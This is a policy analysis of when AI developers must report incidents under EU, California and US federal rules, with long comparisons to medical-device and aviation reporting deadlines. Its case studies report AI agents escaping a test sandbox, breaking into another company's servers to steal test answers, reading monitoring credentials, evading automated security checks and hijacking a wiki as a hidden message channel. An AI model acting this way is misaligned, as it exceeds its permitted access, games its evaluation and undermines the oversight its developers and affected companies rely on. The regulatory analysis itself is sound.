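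Under these definitions, a foreign intelligence service's theft of all the weights of a company's best model would not count as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt as a result. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this an exceptionally high bar for a duty as basic and inexpensive as reporting.

Only the deception test can apply when no harm has occurred, and all four of its elements must be present. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, so deceiving an outsider isn't enough. The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so developers don't have to report deception that such a test produces. It must also occur in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the figures of 50 people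 and $1 billion apply here too.

### Control incidents in US federal guidance

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to disclose such behaviour when it discovers it in testing, unless the event involves a data breach, investors, consumer harm or a regulated sector. A bill in Congress would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.

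The October guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the agent's task or protect human oversight. An event during development, testing or use can count, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

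NIST, NSA and CISA contrast this with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But a control incident can also happen without any hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it was supposed to leave alone.

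The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. If hostile text on a web page takes over an agent, or someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes an attack on a hospital that a criminal orders an agent to carry out, because the agent is following its operator's instructions.

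This exclusion is clear in principle but hard to apply on the first day of an incident. If a malicious email causes a bank's agent to send harmful files to suppliers, the bank at first sees only that the agent did something no staff member requested. The event looks like a control incident until somebody finds the email. A company could immediately report that the files were sent and settle the category later, but a reluctant one could delay its report for weeks while it looks for an attacker.

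The word "uninstructed" is also open to dispute. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. If testers tell a model to break into one system and it breaks into another, a company could argue that the model was following instructions. Including implicit limits weakens that argument, since testers do not want an agent to attack outsiders. The agencies largely let companies decide what counts as "significant" and advise them to set their own criteria and severity scores.

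### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-2026, OpenAI tested how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

The sandbox had been failing for weeks before the breach. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After OpenAI reset the board and closed the security holes behind it, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two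 days, according to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

The agents then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test they were taking. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of other outside parties.

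On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, after working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but had put less effort into avoiding people. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so a simple accident is a poor explanation for the attack.

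### Was the breach reportable?

The breach does not fit the AI Act's list of harms well. Nobody was physically injured, Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The stolen code might count as harm to property, but only if a court accepted that copying is harm and that this harm was serious. A stronger argument is that the breach infringed fundamental rights, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as one of them. That would depend on whose data the agents reached, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data. They think the definition arguably does not cover the breach.

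The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes it much easier to decide whether an incident must be reported. Agents that run code on another company's servers and take its credentials have caused a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense of the term.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Much could depend on the circumstances. Here, Hugging Face has customers in the EU, OpenAI had signed the Code, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. The case for a report would be much weaker if an entirely unreleased model from a company that hadn't signed the Code attacked a firm with no European business.

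Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Since nobody was hurt, only its deception test could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met it. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions and try to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task, and in July it wasn't publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about evaluations is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because a breach with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than one with mass casualties.

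Fischer and Presta conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report. They say no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

The breach is clearly a control incident under the federal guidance. The agents left the sandbox without being told to, defeated OpenAI's security measures and harmed an outsider. Even the escape that OpenAI's team noticed in May would probably have qualified, since a control incident doesn't have to affect anyone else. But the guidance appeared three months after the breach, and compliance is voluntary.

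### The German wiki

Agents can also cause trouble without doing damage that a regulator could measure. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something their developer didn't want. These facts come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

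OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so the event hardly fits Article 3(49). Taking over someone else's website might be a cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, but it is doubtful that posting on an abandoned wiki is a serious one.

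The state definition fits even less well. A hidden message channel could help agents avoid monitoring, but 18,000 wiki posts don't demonstrate an increased risk of mass death. The federal definition fits well. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised communication with external parties as an example of what a control incident can involve, and two months of it is hard to dismiss as insignificant.

A lower reporting threshold would not have solved the detection problem. A company can only report events it has noticed, and none of the monitoring in place detected the takeover.

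### Harm or near miss

The warnings in May and June are the best evidence for requiring reports before harm occurs. Models had reached the open internet, but a rule based on harm would not have required a report until somebody was hurt or lost property. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If the law had required a report in June, on-call staff would at least have had to ask whether the alert was more than an operational nuisance. A warning might also have prompted companies such as Hugging Face to check their systems.

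A report might also have changed nothing. OpenAI's staff knew more about the evaluation than any official would have, and they let it continue. An agency with only a short notice and no power to demand more information could easily have taken no action.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if laws require reports only after mass casualties or huge losses, governments will mostly receive reports of events they would have heard of anyway. They want companies to report information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. The breach would meet all three criteria. The first criterion is hard to enforce because a company would have to guess what would surprise an official. The company could also say afterwards that it had found the event unremarkable, whereas a security failure is much easier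 to establish.

The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. If each escape needed its own report, a small state agency would struggle to find the important ones. But if companies reported no escapes, the agency would not know how common they are, which is crucial to understanding the industry's testing.

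Summaries would reduce the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports in which companies combine and anonymise events. Similarly, a European device maker can agree with a regulator to summarise incidents that share a known cause. For example, an AI developer could report that its agents left the sandbox 300 times in a quarter through the same two flaws, but would file an individual report when an agent reached someone else's system.

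The federal definition of a near miss would be too broad for a mandatory rule. It covers events with a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident, and a developer testing a capable hacking agent with its filters off can foresee such a risk every day. A mandatory rule needs to be based on an observable event, such as a blocked attempt to use a stolen password or a connection to an address outside the test network. Lawmakers could also avoid much of the dispute by treating the escape itself as the incident, as aviation regulators do with runway incursions.

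### Unreleased models

The most capable models are usually not yet available to the public. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their own models first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Reporting duties that begin only at release don't cover the period when a developer knows least about what its model will do.

In the EU, it is uncertain whether the duties apply before a model is released. A recital of the EU AI Act excludes product-oriented research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 2(8) makes this exclusion a rule. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also lists research and development before release as exempt. OpenAI says the main driver of the breach was an internal research model that it had never put on the market. Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's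 reporting rules.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews, in comments quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

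The comparison shows why the escape matters to Europeans, but not that the Act covers it. The escape probably doesn't fit Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions, even though the agent had left the simulation and reached Hugging Face's servers. The Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data about a system, and the escape was an accident.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the Act could apply once a company uses a model for its own work. Recital 97 gives this reading some support. It exempts a company's own model from the obligations when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, which suggests that other internal uses may be covered.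 Apollo's reading would help bring an agent's escape under the Act if it happened while the agent was writing OpenAI's software. It helps less with the breach, because OpenAI was still evaluating the models, not using them for its own work.

GPT-5.6 Sol may provide the strongest link to EU law. If it was already on the EU market, its evaluation wasn't pre-release testing. A provider could argue that the version in the sandbox was a different, unreleased model because its filters were switched off. But that argument would let any company escape its duties by changing a setting, so it makes more sense to treat models with the same weights as the same model for this purpose. OpenAI could still reply that the other model involved, which was unreleased, did most of the damage.

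The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

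American rules handle unreleased models better. California's statute covers developers once they begin training a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development and internal use. California's high threshold, not the model's release date, limits which incidents must be reported. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the federal guidance is intended especially for models that are not yet deployed or that have reduced safeguards. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

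A good reason for a research exemption is that developers need to provoke bad behaviour to understand it, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment, since a company could avoid reporting by doing the assessment badly or not at all. They recommend minimum testing requirements to remove that incentive.

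This reason is much weaker once an agent leaves the sandbox. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and it made no difference to the company whether the agents on its servers had been released. Küsters points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. The Commission official draws a similar boundary, but companies could rely on it more if it were in the Act.

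### Deception and catastrophic risk before an investigation

In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell from public information whether the agents involved in the breach had tried to conceal their actions. At the end of August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had evaded automated security checks, which makes deception more plausible. Outside specialists had to investigate to establish this, but California gives developers only days to report.

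Even complete logs may not show why a model acted as it did. If an agent deletes a record of its commands, the log would look the same whether it was hiding them or clearing disk space. The model's written reasoning can help explain the action, but it isn't reliable. The developer has to judge which explanation is right, and it has an interest in choosing the harmless one.

"Materially increased catastrophic risk" is even harder to apply. Suppose a developer estimated the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 before a breach and 2 in 10,000 after it. The risk has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.01 percentage points, and the statute doesn't specify whether the relative or absolute increase matters. In practice, the developer can't reliably estimate either figure. One could argue that the breach met this element because California's definition lists a cyberattack without meaningful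 human oversight as a type of incident. Arnold and Llerena would reply that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, so greater capability alone can't be enough.

Their main objection is that the deception test requires a developer to have much of the information an investigation needs before it reports, when the purpose of a report is to produce that information. American medical device law avoids this problem by requiring a report when information "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to an injury. A similar phrase in the state laws would let a developer report suspected deception without proving it. Lawmakers could also replace the deception test with one based on events that appear in logs, such as an agent disabling a monitor, using login details that nobody gave it or entering another organisation's system.

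### The case for narrow thresholds

Narrow thresholds have advantages. In the first hours of a breach, the engineers who could write a good report are often the ones trying to stop it. Agencies also have limited staff, and a report that nobody reads takes up the company's time without protecting anyone. Reports may also contain trade secrets or describe a security hole that is still open, so each additional report increases the risk of a leak.

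Companies also need to know what the law requires before a regulator fines them for breaking it. In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A death or an injury is relatively easy to recognise, but two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an agent's behaviour was unexpected. This is a good argument for harm tests and for triggers based on recorded events. It doesn't support the deception test, because that test is unclear even though it is narrow.

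How much these drawbacks matter depends on what a company has to send. Arnold and Llerena accept limiting demanding disclosures to narrow categories of events. But they think a short notice can cover a wider range, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency or officials ask for one. The existing state laws set a very high threshold for reporting, yet require only a very short report. A company whose model had contributed to 50 deaths would initially have to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

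## How product-safety laws set deadlines

Lawmakers who set a deadline for reporting incidents decide when the clock starts, how much time companies get for events of different severity, and what the first report must contain. These choices depend on one another. A two-day limit is generous if the clock starts only when the company has finished investigating, but almost impossible to meet if the first report has to explain the cause.

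### Delays before the clock starts

Suppose the infusion pump first runs too fast on 1 March, but the nurse on duty blames a colleague for the empty drug bag. On 15 March another nurse recognises the fault. The hospital's technician calls the manufacturer on 25 March, and the manufacturer reports to the FDA on 24 April, the last day that US law allows. The total delay has three parts:

- from occurrence to detection, 14 days;
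- from detection to the manufacturer's awareness, 10 days;
- from awareness to the report, 30 days.

The FDA learns of the fault after 54 days, even though the manufacturer has met its deadline. Cutting the deadline from 30 days to 15 would shorten that delay by only 28%, because the deadline limits only the time between when the manufacturer becomes aware and when it reports.

An AI incident can go undetected for longer than any of these deadlines. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months and the company's monitoring did not detect it, so even a 24-hour limit would not have led to a report during that time.

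American device law also includes a measure to shorten the time between detection and awareness. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* describes confusion about whether those ten days begin when the event happens, when a nurse or doctor learns of it, when the risk manager hears of it, or when staff conclude that the device contributed. The FDA says they begin when medical personnel have the information.

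Separate deadlines for each company in a supply chain can add up. Importers have 30 days to tell a device's manufacturer about a dangerous malfunction, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), and the manufacturer then has another 30 days to tell the FDA. The FDA could wait 60 days for a report without either company being late. An AI law would have the same problem if it set consecutive deadlines for a bank, its software supplier and the model's developer.

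### Time limits in current law

| Products | When the clock starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | An employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent remedial action is needed |
| EU medical devices | The first employee or representative receives information about the event | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
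| US medicines | The company first receives the information | 15 calendar days for a serious and unexpected reaction |
| EU medicines | The company learns of the suspected reaction | 15 days if serious; 90 days if not |
| US consumer products | The company has information that reasonably supports a report | 24 hours, after an investigation of normally no more than 10 working days |
| US vehicle defects | The manufacturer determines that a defect affects safety | 5 working days |
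| US automated vehicles | The company has notice of a crash, even an unverified one | 5 days for the more serious crashes; monthly reports for some others |
| US aviation | The accident or listed incident happens | Immediately; a written report within 10 days of an accident |
| EU aviation | A person, and then their organisation, becomes aware | 72 hours for each |

The length of a deadline can be misleading unless the reader knows when it starts. The US Consumer Product Safety Act, as quoted by Lexaris, requires companies to inform the regulator "immediately", which the agency's regulations define as within 24 hours. But those regulations also normally allow up to five working days for information to reach the responsible executive, and ten more for an investigation. A company could therefore take 16 working days, or more than three weeks, to send a report under the 24-hour rule. A European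 device maker has only 15 calendar days to report most serious incidents.

The rule on vehicle defects has an even weaker starting point, because the five days begin only when the manufacturer determines that the defect is related to safety. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 because their ignition switches could slip out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Some of its employees had known about the switches for about a decade, and the company admitted in a settlement with NHTSA that it had missed the five-day limit. A federal court held in the 1980s that a carmaker can't avoid its duties by declining to reach a conclusion, but a regulator usually needs a long investigation to prove that a carmaker has done this.

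### Shorter deadlines for more serious events

EU device law sets reporting deadlines mainly by the harm to health and partly by whether it was foreseeable. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), nonbinding guidance from a body of national regulators, explains that a serious deterioration is "unanticipated" if the manufacturer didn't consider its cause in the risk analysis. A manufacturer can therefore have either 10 or 15 days to report a patient's hospitalization, depending on which causes its risk analysis covered before the device went on sale.

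In the United States, medical device manufacturers have 30 days to report a patient's death, the same limit as for a malfunction that hurt nobody. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators' rules, lists shorter limits for device-related deaths in Canada (10 days) and Japan (15 days).

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* sets the shorter US deadline of five working days for reportable events that require remedial action "to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The manufacturer may realise that action is needed from a trend across many small events, none of which would have looked urgent alone. The FDA can also request five-day reports in writing, and the manufacturer must then send one for every later event of the same kind in similar devices, for as long as the agency specifies. This lets the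 regulator shorten the deadline for a known problem without changing it for everyone else.

Regulators have recently been giving companies more time to report incidents. In 2025, NHTSA revised its order on automated vehicles to extend the limit for serious crashes from one day to five. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would extend the limit for medical devices from 15 days to 30, while keeping shorter limits for deaths, serious deterioration in health and public health threats. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), national governments broadly support the proposed changes to incident reporting, although several worry about the cumulative effect of simplifying so many rules at once.

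### Whose knowledge counts

The employee who first hears about an incident is rarely the one who files reports. For ordinary 30-day reports, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) treats a manufacturer as aware when any employee knows of the incident, even if that employee is a repair technician who tells nobody.

The rule for urgent reports is narrower. Unless the FDA has asked for five-day reports, the five-day clock starts only when the need for remedial action becomes known to someone who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job involves collecting and reporting adverse events. This is reasonable because a technician may not be able to tell that one broken pump is part of a national problem, but it also means a junior engineer can recognise the danger days before the clock starts.

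Under the EU rule, if a manufacturer has outsourced its complaint handling, the clock starts when the first person at the contractor receives the complaint. The Medical Device Coordination Group says explicitly that the clock starts then, not when the investigation ends. The day of receipt is day 0, and the manufacturer counts calendar days from the following day.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's team noticed the internet access in late May. If that access had been reportable within 15 days of any employee learning of it, the report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face announced the attack. If the clock had started only when senior managers recognised a serious security failure, it might not have started until July.

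These rules all assume that a person learns of the incident first. AI companies often use software to monitor their agents, and an alert can go unread for two weeks. Under the American definition, an "employee" must have acquired the information, so the clock arguably would not start until someone read the alert. Starting it with every alert would be too strict, because monitors raise many false alarms. A lawmaker could instead give companies a fixed time to review alerts above a certain severity, and treat the companies as aware of the incident when that time runs out.

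### What a company should have known

If a deadline started only when a company actually knew about a problem, the company could avoid the deadline by not looking for problems. Some laws therefore treat a company as knowing what it would have found with reasonable care. Under this "should have known" standard, no one has to prove that a particular manager read a particular email.

US consumer product regulations treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care to check whether complaints were true. After ten working days, the Consumer Product Safety Commission assumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found, unless the company can show that it reasonably needed longer. A heater manufacturer that leaves forty letters about smoke unread is still treated as knowing what it would have learned by investigating them.

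NHTSA's order on automated vehicles makes delay harder in another way. A company has notice of a crash when it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts.

American device law applies a similar concept to the content of the report rather than to when the reporting period begins. According to the eCFR, a manufacturer must include everything "reasonably known" to it, which covers information it already has, could get by contacting the hospital, or could learn by testing the device.

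A due-care standard would suit AI developers better than a rule that treated them as knowing everything in their records. A large developer may store logs of millions of agent sessions a day, and nobody could read them all, so it would make little sense to say that the company knew about a break-in as soon as its servers recorded it. It is reasonable to ask whether competent monitoring would have found the break-in, and how soon. But no settled standard defines competent monitoring of AI agents, so early cases would depend heavily on expert witnesses. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by requiring specific checks, such as a daily search for connections from test environments to outside addresses.

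### Incomplete first reports

Short deadlines are practical only if the first report can be incomplete. Under US aviation rules, the operator's first notice covers facts it can establish quickly: the aircraft, the pilot, the time and place, the number of people killed or seriously injured, and the nature of the accident as far as the operator knows it. The notice doesn't have to include the cause. Drug companies likewise need only four pieces of information before they send a case to the FDA: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event.

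Medical device makers can submit a report before they have all the information. In the US, a manufacturer that can't complete the form must explain why and describe its attempts to get the missing information. It sends anything it learns later in a supplemental report. The EU also accepts an incomplete initial report, and its Medical Device Coordination Group does not consider a hospital's slow reply a good reason for missing the deadline.

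The same guidance covers cases where a manufacturer's assessment changes. In its example, a manufacturer receives a complaint on 1 June 2022 and decides that the incident isn't serious. New information on 1 July shows that it is, so the manufacturer has until 16 July to report. If the manufacturer then hears on 2 July that the patient has died, the 10-day limit applies and the report is due by 12 July. The form has to include both when the manufacturer first heard of the event and when it learned that the event was reportable, so a regulator can see how much time passed between the two.

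A manufacturer can also correct a report that turns out to be unnecessary. The EU form lets it file a final report on a "non-reportable incident" once it has established the cause and shown that the incident wasn't serious. Without this option, a cautious company might hesitate to report early, for fear that unnecessary reports would stay in the regulator's statistics.

EU aviation law also sets deadlines for the reports that follow the first notice. When an organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original notification and, in principle, its final results within three months. This allows a short first notice without letting the organisation postpone its explanation indefinitely.

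### How often companies miss the deadline

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measures how well device makers keep to the 30-day limit. The study covers 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the study compares the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

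| Time between the two dates | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports. That figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with valid dates, about 600,000 (16%) were late.

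Two thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Extending the limit from 30 to 60 days, to give companies more time to check their facts, would still have left most of them late. Manufacturers were somewhat more punctual in reporting deaths than malfunctions. By the study's counts, at least 7% of reports about deaths were late, compared with 14% of reports about malfunctions, but 1,004 reports of deaths still missed the deadline.

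Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together sent 54.8% of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Medical Device Network reports that the average manufacturer was late with 23.4% of its reports, well above the rate for all reports combined. Many smaller companies must therefore also be late often, although they contribute few reports to the total.

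Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, and its manufacturer sent all of those reports in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told Schneider that these spikes make it hard for the FDA to stop late reporting before it happens.

Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020 it reviewed two million service records dating back to 2018, and that its late reports came from this review rather than from customer complaints it had held back. Even if that is true, under the any-employee rule a manufacturer can become legally aware of an event when a technician writes it down. AI developers could easily be in the same position with their logs.

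The true rate of compliance may well be lower than the study found, because most of the study's limits would hide late reports. Manufacturers supplied the dates, so a company that recorded a date of awareness later than the true one would look punctual. The FDA's database doesn't show which reports had a five-day limit, so an urgent report that arrived on day 25 would count as on time. The study also leaves out events that companies never reported, and it can't measure the time before a company became aware of an event. Nor can it show why companies were late or whether patients suffered as a result.

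Late reporting also occurs with medicines. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that about 10% of the reports it studied, made to the FDA from 2004 to 2014, missed the 15-day limit. Unlike with devices, reports that involved a death were more likely to be late. Both studies show that companies in heavily regulated industries, with long experience of reporting, still miss deadlines regularly. The studies cover different rules and use different data, so they don't show that a shorter limit leads to better compliance.

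Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA require a date of awareness in electronic reports and publish a list of companies that file many reports late. The first change would cost very little, and the FDA needs it to enforce the deadline because almost one report in six doesn't show when the reporting period began.

### Speed and accuracy

An early report is useful if someone can act on it, for instance by disconnecting a pump or changing a stolen password. But it may be wrong, because investigators have had little time. If a regulator warns every hospital about the wrong component, hospital staff waste time and are less likely to heed the next warning.

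The facts about an incident can emerge slowly. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach 41 days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A complete report within 15 or even 30 days would have required guessing how the agents had behaved. A notice within two days that an agent had run code on production servers and taken credentials could have been accurate and would still have warned other companies.

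The conflict between speed and accuracy therefore depends mostly on what the first report has to contain. Asking for observed facts first and explanations later removes much of the conflict, but it creates more paperwork because companies have to file at least twice and officials have to match each follow-up to the right notice. A staged system also works only if somebody checks that the later reports arrive.

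No deadline in product-safety law is short enough to ensure that a report arrives in time to help stop a fast attack. Much of the Hugging Face breach took place within 13 hours. Even the EU's two-day limit can last longer than two calendar days, because the EU's general rules on time limits require a period of two days or more to include at least two working days. If a company learns of a threat on a Friday, it may have until Tuesday to report it. These deadlines are better suited to warning other potential victims and preserving evidence than to emergency response.

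### Grading cyber incidents by severity

Physical injury is a convenient basis for a deadline because people can usually recognise it quickly. A hospital knows the same day that a patient has died, even if it doesn't know why. After a computer intrusion, the company may know that somebody copied a file but need weeks to establish what was in it, whether the thief can read it and who could be harmed. The intrusion may also cause no physical injury. If AI law copied the EU's limits of 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious incidents, most cyber incidents, including some of the most dangerous, would get the 15-day limit.

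The rule for changed assessments would help only partly. If a developer first believes that an intruder copied test data and discovers a month later that the files contained medical records, a new 15-day period would begin then, and the report could arrive 45 days after the company first learned of the intrusion. A company that investigated slowly would have even longer. EU device law limits this delay by requiring a report within the original deadline whenever the manufacturer is uncertain whether an incident is serious. Because uncertainty is normal after an intrusion, the same rule for AI would make most successful intrusions reportable at once. That would be acceptable if the first notice took an hour to write, but not if it required a full forensic analysis.

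The EU's two-day category for serious public health threats is a better model than the limits based on injury. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists a cyberattack related to life-supporting devices as an example of such a threat. The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a patient to be hurt, because it can tell from the type of device how serious the harm could be. The European Commission's proposal would also have device makers' severe cyber incidents reported to cybersecurity agencies when they don't meet the medical definition of a serious incident, which suggests that the Commission doesn't expect a health-based definition to cover them all.

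The American five-day test, which depends on the need for remedial action, is harder to apply to AI. A device recall is expensive and visible, so the need for one is a good sign of severity. But an AI developer can tighten a filter within an hour, and might do so after even a trivial incident. The FDA's definition of remedial action also excludes routine maintenance and servicing, and a developer that updates its model every week could describe almost any correction as routine.

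Deadlines for cyber incidents could instead depend on facts that a company can often establish on the first day. These include whether the attacker or agent still has access, gained administrator access, or reached another organisation's systems, and whether those systems run something like a hospital or a power grid. A company would have to send a notice within hours if an agent still controlled a hospital's server, but could wait for a periodic summary if the agent had only briefly opened a folder of public documents. Early logs can be incomplete, and a skilled intruder may have altered them, so a company should have to use the shorter deadline until it can rule out continuing access.

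## Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Some rules on AI incidents set deadlines as short as 24 hours for a first report, while others set no numerical deadline. The rules also differ on when the reporting period starts, so a developer can face several due dates for the same intrusion.

### Limits in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets reporting deadlines by type of harm for providers that have signed the Code of Practice. The time starts when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident.

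| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

EU device law would allow 15 days to report most intrusions. The Code allows five, which is less than it allows for a death. The shorter deadline is reasonable because an intruder may still be inside a network and other companies may have time to protect themselves, whereas it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

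The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its role, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't yet have some of this information, it can note what is missing. The root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

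An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk from the model. The Code sets no limit on how long that may take. EU aviation law is stricter and calls for final results within three months of the first notification. The Code also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

The Code's reporting period starts when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it can start later than the period for medical devices, which starts when the first employee hears of the event. A signatory could investigate an intrusion for weeks before learning that its own model was responsible. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a report when a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. The sensible reading is therefore that a well-founded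 suspicion counts as awareness.

Signatories also have to look for incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to contact them.

### "Without undue delay"

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed number of days to report an incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to report "without undue delay", so it must be able to justify the time it took. It would have a good reason for a delay if it spent two days stopping an attack, but a weak one if it was waiting for a complete investigation.

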